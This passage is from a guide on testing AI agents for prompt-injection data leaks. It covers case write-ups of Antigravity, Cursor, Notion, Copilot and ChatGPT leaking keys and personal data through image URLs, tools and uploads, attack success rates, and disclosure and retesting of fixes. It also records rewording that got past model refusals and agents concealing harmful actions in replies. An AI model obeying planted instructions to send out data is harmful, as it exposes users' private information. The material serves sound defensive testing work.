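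Google has since fixed at least two other flaws in Antigravity, neither of which was one of the leaks from Windsurf. In January 2026 it fixed a flaw that exposed users' login tokens, according to Lumia Security (2026). CyberScoop reports that Google patched another on 28 February, after Pillar Security reported it on 6 January. That flaw let attackers run their own code even in the product's Secure Mode.

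Antigravity could still leak data through image addresses in a demonstration published on 17 June 2026, more than a year after Rehberger first reported this leak to Windsurf. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) hid instructions in a web page's title. Antigravity's agent read a planted key from the computer's settings and put it into the address of an image, which the chat window loaded. The agent had first asked the user to approve generating a "visual debug token", without showing the command or the destination, and the user agreed. No repair date is known for either of the leaks that came from Windsurf.

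### Shared components, shared code and common designs

Two products can have the same leak because they contain the same component, because one began as a copy of the other, or because their designers independently made the same choice. The reason affects how much a tester can learn from the first report and who has to fix the leak.

A shared component is the easiest to check. Cursor and Windsurf both build on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which contains the Chromium browser engine. The security firm OX Security suspected that Cursor and Windsurf were shipping old versions of Chromium with known flaws. According to BeyondMachines, OX Security tested an exploit for one of these flaws. It worked on old versions of VS Code and failed on the current version, which has an updated engine, but it worked on the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf. The VS Code results showed that the exploit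 was sound and that an update stops it, so outdated Chromium is by far the most likely explanation for its success on Cursor and Windsurf.

The exploit crashed the editor without sending any data out, so it proves that the flaw is present but not that it leaks data. The vendor can fix the flaw by installing the newer engine, but users can't do this themselves. OX Security contacted both companies on 12 October 2025, and Windsurf had not replied by the time OX Security published.

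The model is also a shared component. Rehberger found that Gemini, Google's model, follows instructions written in invisible characters. He first reported this when Google's chatbot was called Bard, and later found it in Jules, Google's coding agent, and in Antigravity. He argues that every application built on Gemini inherits the weakness, although a vendor can strip out such characters before the text reaches the model. Anyone whose product uses Gemini therefore has reason to test for it.

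Shared code is less predictable because each company changes its copy separately. Once Google had its own copy of Windsurf's code, a fix by either company would not automatically reach the other's product. Each product therefore needs its own test, and the result for one can go out of date even if the other hasn't changed. A tester should also check what the new owner added, such as the separate allowlist for Antigravity's browser agent.

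Products can also share a leak without sharing any code. The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing code editors with AI agents and named the flaws he found "IDEsaster". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs. By December 2025 the set included more than 30 flaws, and 24 of them were listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The products included GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, the Zed editor and JetBrains' agent Junie. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) he was most surprised that the same attack chains worked on every product tested.

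Marzouk explains that the makers of these tools considered the risks of the agent but not those of the editor underneath it, whose features they treated as safe because they had been there for years. Suppose an editor has always downloaded any outside file that a project's settings refer to. This does little harm while a developer writes the settings. Once an agent can write them, a stranger's hidden instructions can make the agent put a password into the file's address, and the editor sends the password when it tries to download the file. The agent never uses a web tool, so a tester who lists only the agent's tools will miss this leak. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* makes the same point about editors that weren't designed with agents in mind.

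Every tested tool had at least one flaw that an attacker could use, which is a strong reason to test any other coding agent. The tools may have differed in how they leaked and how often, and the finding is only weak evidence about office assistants, which don't sit on top of a code editor.

Products with the same design can leak data through different tools. A second HiddenLayer advisory (2025) describes a test on the coding assistant Qodo Gen that closely resembles the company's README test on Windsurf. Qodo Gen's agent also found a made-up key in the project and sent it to a logging address, then reported that it had completed the update. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that a README could make Cursor's agent read a user's private login keys and send them out through a tool for drawing diagrams. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3. A tester who had searched Cursor for a copy of Windsurf's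 URL-reading tool might have missed the diagram tool, so it's better to search for anything that makes a network request.

When a leak comes from a design that several products share, no supplier can fix it for all of them. Each vendor has to find and close the leak in its own product. Cursor's new version, for example, did not fix the leak in Qodo Gen.

### When the attack doesn't work

Rehberger's attack on the Files API worked on the first try. Claude then refused similar instructions for a long time, until he found wording it would follow. A tester who started during the refusals might well have concluded that the product was safe, even though the allowlist allowed uploads the whole time.

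A failed replication shows only that one set of instructions, with one model and one configuration, didn't cause a leak on the day of the test. To find out whether data can still leave by the same route, the tester needs to try the route without an attack. In the Files API case, the tester would open a second Anthropic account and, as an ordinary user, ask Claude to upload a canary file there with the second account's key. If the file arrives, the route is open and only the model's refusal prevented the leak. If the sandbox rejects the key, the missing check is now in place, and rewording the instructions won't get a file out with that key.

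Sometimes the model will refuse the direct request too, so the tester still can't tell whether the exit is open. The tester can then try the upload from the sandbox's command line, if the product gives access to it, or ask the vendor to do so and share the log.

The attack may also fail because the tester's plan doesn't include the feature, an administrator has switched it off, or the vendor has fixed the product without announcing it. If the software runs on the user's own computer, the tester can install an old version and confirm that the attack works there, as OX Security did with VS Code. If the attack fails on the old version too, the test is faulty. This check is rarely possible with a hosted service, because the vendor replaces the old version for everyone at once. The best substitute is usually to test directly whether data can leave the product by the route the attack uses.

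Even a well-supported negative result rules out a leak only through the route the tester tried. If Google had required approval for read_url_content, an attempt to reproduce the leak through that tool would have failed, but Antigravity would still have leaked data through images and its browser.

The tester should therefore write more than "not reproduced" in the test report, and state whether the environment blocked the transfer, the model declined while the exit stayed open, or nobody could determine whether the exit was open. A buyer can rely on a block for as long as the vendor keeps it in place. If the model merely declined, the buyer should treat the product as having the leak.

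## Measuring how often an agent leaks, and deciding whether to release

If a canary from the payroll file reaches the logging server, and nothing arrives in the clean runs, the tester has proved that the office assistant can leak payroll data, even if later attacks fail. A hundred runs without a leak prove much less, because a differently worded attack might still work.

A tester can miss a leak by chance. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A tester who runs it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no leak, and needs 29 runs to get that chance below 5%.

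How often a model follows instructions to leak data matters when the agent must be able to send data out. An assistant that answers email, for example, must be able to send email, so much of the protection depends on how the model behaves. If a vendor has blocked every way the payroll file could leave, it doesn't need to know how often the model would follow an instruction to send it.

### What counts as a success

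The attack success rate depends on what the people running a test count as an attempt and what they count as a success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in scenarios such as an assistant checking a user's email. Each participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could control. An attack succeeded only if the text made the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's reply also had to show no sign of that action.

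Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by attempts, which is fairer to the models because it counts the failures that participants didn't submit. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. Per attempt, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

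The definition of success matters as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid the action in only about half of those. A leak test should count all of them, because the data is gone whether or not the user notices. (Some of the harmful actions weren't leaks. In one scenario, the agent marked an important email as read.)

An average success rate can also hide how many scenarios an attacker can break. Only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 worked, but they broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Testers should therefore report both the share of attempts that worked and the number of scenarios broken.

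### Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

The success rate per attempt, p, is the right measure when an attacker sends only one poisoned document to a stranger's agent. A more persistent attacker needs only one of k attempts to work. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in 100.

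An adaptive attacker uses each result to adjust the next attempt. This attacker's success rate depends on skill, time and how much the attacker can see. No formula gives the rate, so the tester has to measure it and record those conditions with the result. In the competition, participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their filters. Most real attackers have less information and face more defences, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound. The bound covers only attacks that work within a single turn, because the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several.

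### What a clean result can rule out

If n independent attempts produce no leak, the usual 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the rate p at which n attempts would produce no leaks only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials.

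Repeating one attack doesn't produce independent evidence about other attacks. Rahman and Kim's openly worded attacks on GPT-4o failed in all 200 trials, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on their success rate. That bound was fair for the ten wordings they had tried, but it didn't apply to the reworded versions, some of which succeeded every time.

A tester who runs ten attacks 30 times each has 300 trials of those ten attacks. As a sample of everything an attacker might write, those 300 trials are closer to ten, and ten trials without a leak are compatible with an attack success rate as high as 26%. Once each attack has run enough times to show whether it works, it's usually better to spend a limited budget on more varied attacks than on more repeats.

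### Why 100 attempts can do worse than the formula predicts

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. For 100 independent attempts at 0.1%, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The measured rate was lower, even though an attacker who learns between attempts should succeed more often than the formula predicts.

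Rounding alone could explain the gap. A true rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 5.4% of the time.

Differences between scenarios would have the same effect. Suppose 93 of 100 scenarios never break and the other seven break on one attempt in 70. The average rate per attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, an attacker will have broken about 76% of the seven weak ones, which is 5.3% of the total. The formula predicts too much because it assumes that every scenario is equally risky, while most of the extra attempts go to scenarios that never break. An attacker who knew which seven were weak would have a 76% chance of breaking any one of them within 100 attempts, so a customer whose own use resembles a weak scenario could face a high risk even when the average is low.

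Results for two older models suggest that such differences are real. The technology news site VentureBeat reports tests of Opus 4.5 by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and figures for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
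|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | About 9.5% |

Rounding can't explain a gap between 63% and 99%. The Opus 4.5 results fall further below the formula's predictions with more attempts, which would happen if some scenarios broke early and others held. The attacker may also have kept trying variations on an idea that didn't work. For Opus 4.7, a breakdown by scenario would help distinguish these explanations from rounding. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show how much one model improved on another.

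How often attacks succeed also depends on where the agent operates. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. On the graphical interface, additional safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a vendor whose agent operates a graphical interface can't rely on the coding result.

Anthropic has since changed benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes 37 scenarios based on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions and calls Fable 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on them. That ranking can't be compared with Opus 4.7's 0.1%, which comes from the earlier benchmark. In the tests, an older model, Opus 4.8, could also answer some requests in place of Fable 5.1, so the results describe a combination of models. Anthropic upgraded the model again on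 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A vendor that switches to the new version has to measure its product's leak rate again.

### The prompt that leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs

A much higher rate came from Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, in which the prompt that an employee had pasted into Claude Code leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, that rate needs a confidence interval. Rahman and Kim use the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate r in n runs, its limits are

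(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With r at 0.96 and n at 25, this gives 0.90 ± 0.09, or about 80% to 99%. The interval applies to this prompt with the model and settings Anthropic used. It can't be extended to other phishing prompts, or to how often employees fall for them, since the exercise describes one employee who did.

There was nothing unusual for the model's defences to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Gray Swan's competition covered only indirect injection, so even a perfect score would not measure resistance to this attack. A vendor has to test direct injection separately.

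The exercise also showed that test material needs careful handling. When the team discussed the working prompt on Anthropic's Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a canary to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What fixed test sets miss

Many testers start with a published set of tasks and attacks, which is inexpensive to run and lets them compare products. The results can depend heavily on which tasks the set contains. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested six models as a fictional bank's assistant. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents, and planted messages telling the assistant to email the attacker personal data it had seen while working. On the benchmark's 16 tasks, most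 models leaked data in around 20% of cases.

The researchers then tried four defences on GPT-4o. Two reduced the rate to zero: a program that scans tool results for injections, and a method that repeats the user's request after each tool call. With 32 more tasks added, covering services such as loans and card management, no defence reached zero, and repeating the request became much less effective. The original zeros were weak evidence because they came from only 64 combinations of 16 tasks and four versions of the attack. Even 64 independent trials without a leak would be compatible with a rate of nearly 5%.

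A defence can also lower the leak rate by stopping the agent from doing its job. On the 48 tasks, the scanning program cut leaks to near zero, but the assistant completed substantially fewer tasks. Testers should therefore report both how often the agent leaks and how often it finishes its normal work.

Leak rates also depend on the kind of data. Five of the six models never leaked the user's password when the attacker asked only for that, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked something in 93% of cases when the attacker asked for other personal data. A tester whose only canary is a password could pass a product that gives away addresses and account balances. The models in this study are old, so its rates don't describe current products, but testers could make the same mistake with any model.

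A fixed set also contains only some of the ways to word an attack. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack that worked on GPT-4o and ran each ten times. The success rates of the five ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%, so the result of a benchmark that included only one of them would have depended heavily on which one it was. An attacker who tried two of the five, chosen at random, would succeed 82% of the time, and one who tried three would succeed 96% of the time. Both figures are higher than the formula's 77% and 89% because this attacker never repeats a wording. Finding a new kind of attack was much harder. The researchers wrote 13, and none worked in 130 trials.

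Small differences in leak rates between products may be due to chance. Rahman and Kim ran the same attacks on GPT-4o twice with the same settings and counted 51 leaks in 160 trials the first time and 64 the second. A vendor that had changed a filter between the two runs might have blamed the filter for the increase.

Test results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A test set collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is, so testers should include attacks that have worked on the strongest models available.

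Developers can also fit a defence too closely to the attacks they already know. Rahman and Kim demonstrated this with a filter that looked for disguised copies of the secret in outgoing data. It caught every disguise they had designed it for, but missed a third of the attempts that used disguises they had held back. The vendor's testers should likewise withhold some attacks from the people who build the defences.

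A benchmark with simulated tools can't find a flaw in the real product's environment. The Files API leak depended on what Anthropic's proxy let through, and a simulated banking environment doesn't include that proxy. A published benchmark is a reasonable first check of the model, but the vendor still has to test the product's own entry points and exits, using testers who adapt their attacks to it.

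### From a rate to a number of leaks

Even an attack success rate of 0.1% can cause regular leaks if the product reads enough hostile text. If a vendor's agents read a million documents a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, they read 100 hostile documents a day. If 0.1% of those cause a leak, there is a leak every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

The table shows what other leak rates would mean for this hypothetical product, and how many independent leak-free trials the vendor would need to support each rate with 95% confidence.

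| Success rate | Leaks a year | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 365 | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 36 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 4 | 30,000 |
| 0.0027% | About 1 | About 110,000 |

To support a claim of no more than one leak a year, testers would need to make about nine times as many attempts as the competition's participants made on Opus 4.5, and every attempt would have to fail. For a product this widely used, testing the model can't realistically establish that leaks will be rare.

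The share of hostile documents is the least certain number in the estimate. If it were one in 1,000, the same product would leak 365 times a year. The vendor can't determine the share by testing before release, and it may rise once attackers learn that the product is worth attacking. Calculating the number of leaks for several values is therefore better than relying on one.

The leaks probably won't be spread evenly over time either. An average rate includes many attacks that never work, but an attacker can keep one that does and send it to everyone. Anthropic gives the example of one email that reaches a thousand inboxes and attacks every agent that summarises them. In the competition, attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. If an email with that success rate reached a thousand users of the same agent, about 500 of them could lose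 data in a day, far more than the estimate for a whole year.

Asking the user to approve each transfer may not prevent many leaks. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests. If users approved hostile requests at the same rate, the 36 leaks would fall to about 34. People may be more careful with a request that looks strange, but the vendor would need to test that with real users.

The vendor also can't count on noticing and fixing leaks after release. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

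### A rate threshold or a rule about exits

A vendor can set a threshold and release the product if its leak rate is below it. This allows the release of products that need open exits, and it lets the vendor check whether a new model has raised the rate. The threshold should apply to the top of the confidence interval rather than the measured rate. One leak in 1,000 attempts is a measured rate of 0.1%, but the top of the Wilson interval is 0.56%, which would mean about 200 leaks a year for the hypothetical product.

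Even then, the vendor can meet the threshold by choosing easy attacks, and the rate doesn't measure how harmful the leaks are. One leaked payroll file, which could harm every employee, is worse than thirty-six leaked lunch invitations. Anthropic considers the likelihood of a failure separately from the damage it could do. It observes that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the possible damage. In April 2026, it decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great.

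The alternative is to block release if any exit is open for sensitive data, however rarely the model uses it. An exit is open if the data can reach someone not entitled to it and nothing in the environment stops the transfer. The tester can check this without an attack. If a canary reaches an outside account, the product fails, even if the vendor switches to a better model or 3,000 attacks have failed.

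Applied to all private data, this rule would ban most useful assistants, since a message to a customer usually contains something private. It also works only for exits the tester knows about. A tester who only confirmed that Cowork's sandbox blocked unapproved addresses would have missed the upload to an attacker's account at an approved address. People trying to break the product can find exits the tester missed, so attack tests are still worth running even when the vendor doesn't intend to use the leak rate.

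The better policy is to apply the exit rule to data that would do serious harm if it leaked, such as passwords, payroll and health records, and a rate threshold to everything else. The clerk's office assistant would fail as it stands, because it can read the payroll file and its web-fetch tool can open an attacker's address. The vendor could limit the addresses the tool opens, but email would still be an exit, and the approval step depends on the user noticing the problem. Removing the assistant's access to the payroll file would close every exit for that file.

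The assistant could then go on sending ordinary email, and the vendor would use the threshold to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Some customers will want an assistant that can work on payroll, and under this policy they can't have one until the vendor can enforce limits on where payroll data goes. That is a real drawback, but no practical number of failed attacks would show that the payroll file was safe while the assistant could still send data out.

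## Reporting a leak and checking the fix

Suppose the clerk's company tests the office assistant and a canary from the fake payroll file arrives on the company's logging server. The company can move the real payroll file out of the assistant's reach that afternoon, but every other customer stays exposed until the vendor changes the product. Testers usually seek that change through coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately and publishing after a fix or at an agreed time.

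### Finding where to send the report

The tester first looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, which explains where to send reports and which flaws they can cover. The policy may be in the security.txt file on the vendor's website, on the vendor's security pages, or on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that handles reports for many companies.

Many vendors have no policy at all. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, University of Edinburgh researchers Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched all these places for each of 264 companies on the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. At 96 of them, or 36%, they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The later version for the USENIX Security conference, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods,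 2026), gives the same two percentages. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but a tester would probably miss them too.

Only 8% of model suppliers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

When a policy does mention AI, what it accepts depends on how it describes the flaw.

| Description in the policy | Mentions | Accepted |
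|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 9 |
| Information disclosure | 9 | 7 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Data leakage | 6 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |

The study's percentages are easy to misread because the numbers behind them are small. Its 71% for prompt injection means 10 of 14 mentions, so at most 10 of the 264 vendors had promised in writing to accept such reports. But only seven vendors rejected AI reports outright, and a vendor that doesn't mention AI may still act on one. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet Cursor had fixed flaws that attackers could reach through prompt injection.

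The same leak can fit several of these descriptions. If a tester calls it a jailbreak, meaning a way to make a model break its own rules, the vendor may reject the report. Google told researchers that it excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. A leak of the payroll file through a stranger's email affects someone else, so the tester should describe it as unauthorised access to a customer's data and say who loses that data. This would also make it harder for the vendor to close the report as a model safety issue, as happened at first with the Files API leak in Claude.

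Some vendors want reports about AI sent to a separate address. Piao and colleagues suspect that data scientists read these reports while software engineers read the ordinary ones, but didn't test this. If the fault is in a proxy or an allowlist, the tester should also send the report through the main security channel, because retraining the model won't fix it.

The policy may also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. 67% of the policies that mention AI had one, compared with 18% of the others. Policies change often. More than fifteen companies revised their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025, so the tester should save a copy of the policy on the day of the report.

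### What to put in the report

Whoever reads the report has to decide quickly whether the leak is real, so the tester should anticipate the common reasons for rejection. In the Edinburgh study, these included a lack of demonstrable impact, a flaw nobody could reproduce, and the view that the model was behaving as expected. A report on the office assistant could contain the following (the figures are invented).

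| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The assistant can read the payroll file, reads email from any sender, and can open any web address. Nothing checks whether the address contains private data. |
| Versions and settings | Web app, default settings, 3 November, with the model name shown in the product. |
| Success rate | 9 of 30 runs leaked data (95% interval 17% to 48%). None of 30 clean runs did. |
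| Canary evidence | Log entries with times, showing the marker planted in the payroll file. |
| Effect on a user | Anyone who knows an employee's email address can obtain the company's salaries. The employee sees a normal summary. |

The conditions matter most because they let the vendor's engineers look for the missing check without relying on the tester's wording. The report should also include the results of any control runs. A suggested fix is useful but optional.

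The vendor will need the working injection text to reproduce the leak. The tester should send it as a separate, clearly labelled attachment through the private channel, because the vendor may use agents to read incoming reports. Anthropic had the same worry when its staff discussed a working prompt on Slack.

The tester then proposes a publication date. Ninety days is a common choice in software security. The vendor should confirm by an earlier date that it has reproduced the leak, and should tell the tester when the fix goes live, so there is time to check it before publication. If the fix is harder than expected, they can move the date. An extension makes more sense when the vendor has already limited the harm, for example by switching off the affected feature.

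### Standards, identifiers and severity scores

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and tells the public about flaws and fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, from confirming the flaw and deciding how urgent it is to developing, testing and releasing a fix. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A tester can ask whether the vendor follows them, and a vendor with no process can use them to build one.

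After a report, the vendor or another authorised body may assign the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The flaw may also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score reflects how an attacker reaches the product, how difficult the attack is, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

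Vendors may also apply their own severity labels, which may not match the CVSS score. Microsoft rated one flaw in its Copilot assistant "Critical" although it scored 8.6. CVSS also has no field for the attack success rate, so the tester has to report it separately.

These systems were developed around software that customers install. A CVE record for such software usually lists the affected versions and the one that contains the fix, so customers can compare them with the version they use. An AI agent product often runs on the vendor's servers, and customers may have no version number to check. The format worked poorly for SearchLeak, a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2026-46401*, stated that there was no information about a newer version with a fix. Microsoft had fixed the leak on its servers, so there was no newer version to list.

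A vendor can also change a hosted product without telling anyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that OpenAI silently fixed a leak in ChatGPT in August 2025 and acknowledged it only in September. A silent fix reaches every customer at once, and nobody can forget to install it, but a later update can bring the leak back without notice.

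The tester can partly make up for this by running the attack on a schedule from the day of the report. The log will then show roughly when the attack stopped working and whether it later started working again.

### Notion AI and the decision to publish

Notion is a workplace application for shared documents, with an assistant that can edit them. The security site breached.company describes how PromptArmor got the assistant to leak a company's hiring records. A user uploaded a candidate's CV that contained hidden instructions and asked the assistant to help update the hiring notes. The assistant put salary expectations and comments on candidates into the address of an image, then added the image to the document. Notion let the user accept or reject the edit, but the browser had already requested the image, so rejecting the edit didn't prevent the leak.

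PromptArmor reported the Notion leak through HackerOne on 24 December 2025. Notion asked for a different format, and PromptArmor sent a new version the same day. On 29 December, Notion closed the report as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and the next day Notion confirmed the leak and released a fix.

Publication seems to have caused the fix, or at least hurried it. Still, Notion closed the report between Christmas and New Year, and a second private message in January might have reached someone who understood it. Other vendors have been slower to respond to publicity. Windsurf's maker gave no date for a fix even after Rehberger published, and the Rovo file attack had no confirmed fix three days after PromptArmor described it.

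The main argument for publishing an unfixed leak is that customers can protect themselves. Notion's customers, for example, could have stopped using the assistant on files from outside. Publication also lets other vendors check their products and gives a vendor that dismissed a valid report a reason to look again. A vendor that has formally decided the report describes no flaw has a weak case for asking for secrecy.

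The main argument against publishing a leak before it is fixed is that attackers read the same reports, while customers of a hosted service can't install a fix themselves and can sometimes do little else to protect their data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) found no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot. If Ravia's team had published before Microsoft fixed it, customers would have had to stop using Copilot or accept the risk.

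A vendor's assurance that nobody has exploited a leak is weak evidence that no attack took place. The researchers who found the 2025 ChatGPT leak knew of no real attacks, but they also said it left no trace on a customer's own network, since the data went out from OpenAI's servers.

How much to publish should depend on what customers can do with the information. If the vendor has rejected the report or missed the agreed date, and customers can turn off a feature or remove some data, the tester should publish the conditions under which the leak occurs, the route by which data leaves, and the workaround. The tester should withhold the injection text, because customers can protect themselves without it. If the only workaround is to stop using the product, the tester should first appeal the decision, ask the reporting platform to mediate, and contact a national cybersecurity agency. If that fails,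 a short warning that the product leaks a certain kind of data is better than silence or a full description. In every case, the tester should tell the vendor the publication date in advance.

The law can require the vendor to notify authorities of a leak, and a customer's contract can set a deadline for the fix.

Some vendors act on a leak report without being pressured. When PromptArmor reported a similar leak in Superhuman's email assistant, Superhuman treated it as a security incident and disabled the vulnerable features while it worked on a fix. PromptArmor ranked this response among the best it had seen.

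### Retesting after a fix

When the vendor announces a fix, the tester needs to check whether it closed the route through which the data leaked or only blocked the reported example. A vendor could block the example by adding the tester's phrases to a filter, training the model to refuse them, or banning the address of the tester's server. Each of these would stop the original attack, but an attacker using different words and a different server might still succeed.

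The tester first repeats the original attack with the same text and settings. The number of runs needed depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. In the invented report above, it worked in 30% of runs. If the fix changed nothing, the attack would still fail nine times in a row 4% of the time. The true rate could have been as low as 17%, so it would be safer to do 17 runs. If any run leaks data, the fix has failed and the tester can stop.

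Next, the tester changes how the instruction gets in but keeps the same route out. The vendor of the office assistant may have started screening incoming email for hidden instructions, so the tester puts the same instruction in a shared file and on a web page. If the canary still arrives through the web-fetch tool, the vendor has protected only one of several entry points.

The tester then keeps the same entry point but tries other ways to get the data out. The assistant might no longer open unfamiliar addresses but still load images from them or look up their domain names. The tester also varies the form of the data, for example by splitting it across several requests.

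If all these attacks fail, the route may still be open and the model may be refusing to use it. The tester therefore asks the assistant directly to send a canary out by the original route, as after a failed replication. The tester reports the route as closed only if the environment blocks the request.

When a researcher found a leak in GitHub's Copilot Chat, GitHub responded by blocking the route data could take out. According to SecurityWeek, it stopped Camo, the service GitHub uses to load outside images, from being used to leak users' sensitive information.

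Finally, the tester should check that the fix hasn't disrupted ordinary work by running the same clean tasks before and after it and comparing how many the assistant completes. A vendor that removes the web-fetch tool will pass every test of that exit, but the clerk can no longer look up a supplier. Customers may then switch the protection off or add exceptions so broad that the leak returns.

The test report should state which of these checks the fix passed. "The reported email no longer leaks data, but the assistant still opens any address on request" is more useful to a buyer than "fixed". A good result on a hosted product applies only to the day of the test, so the vendor should add the attack and its variations to the tests it runs before every update.

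### What happened after earlier fixes

Three products have had enough published leaks to show what became of their fixes. A new leak may defeat an earlier fix, use an exit that the fix never covered, or come from an unrelated flaw. News reports often fail to distinguish these cases. A dash in the table marks a missing date.

| Leak | Product | Reported | Fixed | Relation to earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
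| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | By early August 2025 | First in this series |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Defeated the ShadowLeak fix |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | – | By June 2025 | First in this series |
| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | New flaw in another product |
| CoSnitch | Copilot for consumers | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | New flaw in another product |
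| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | – | By 15 June 2026 | New flaw, same kind of exit as EchoLeak |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | New exit |
| ReLeak, generated files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | New exit |
| ReLeak, Bing image | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Bing again, after the SearchLeak fix |
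| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | – | September 2025 | First in this series |
| PipeLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | – | Spring 2026 | Used an exit the ForcedLeak fix didn't cover |
| SalesBleed | Salesforce Agentforce | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Defeated the control that fixed ForcedLeak |

Of the eight leaks with both dates, five took less than 90 days to fix, two took about three months, and CoSnitch took about eight months. Ninety days is therefore a realistic deadline to propose to a large vendor, although these eight include only leaks that the vendor eventually fixed.

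### ChatGPT: a fix that covered one way of sending data

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that writes reports from websites and, if the user connects them, private accounts such as Gmail. The security firm Radware found that one email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research look up the user's name and address in the inbox, add them to a URL on the attacker's site, and open that URL. The user only had to ask for research on the inbox. After a long period of trial and error, Radware found instructions that worked every time.

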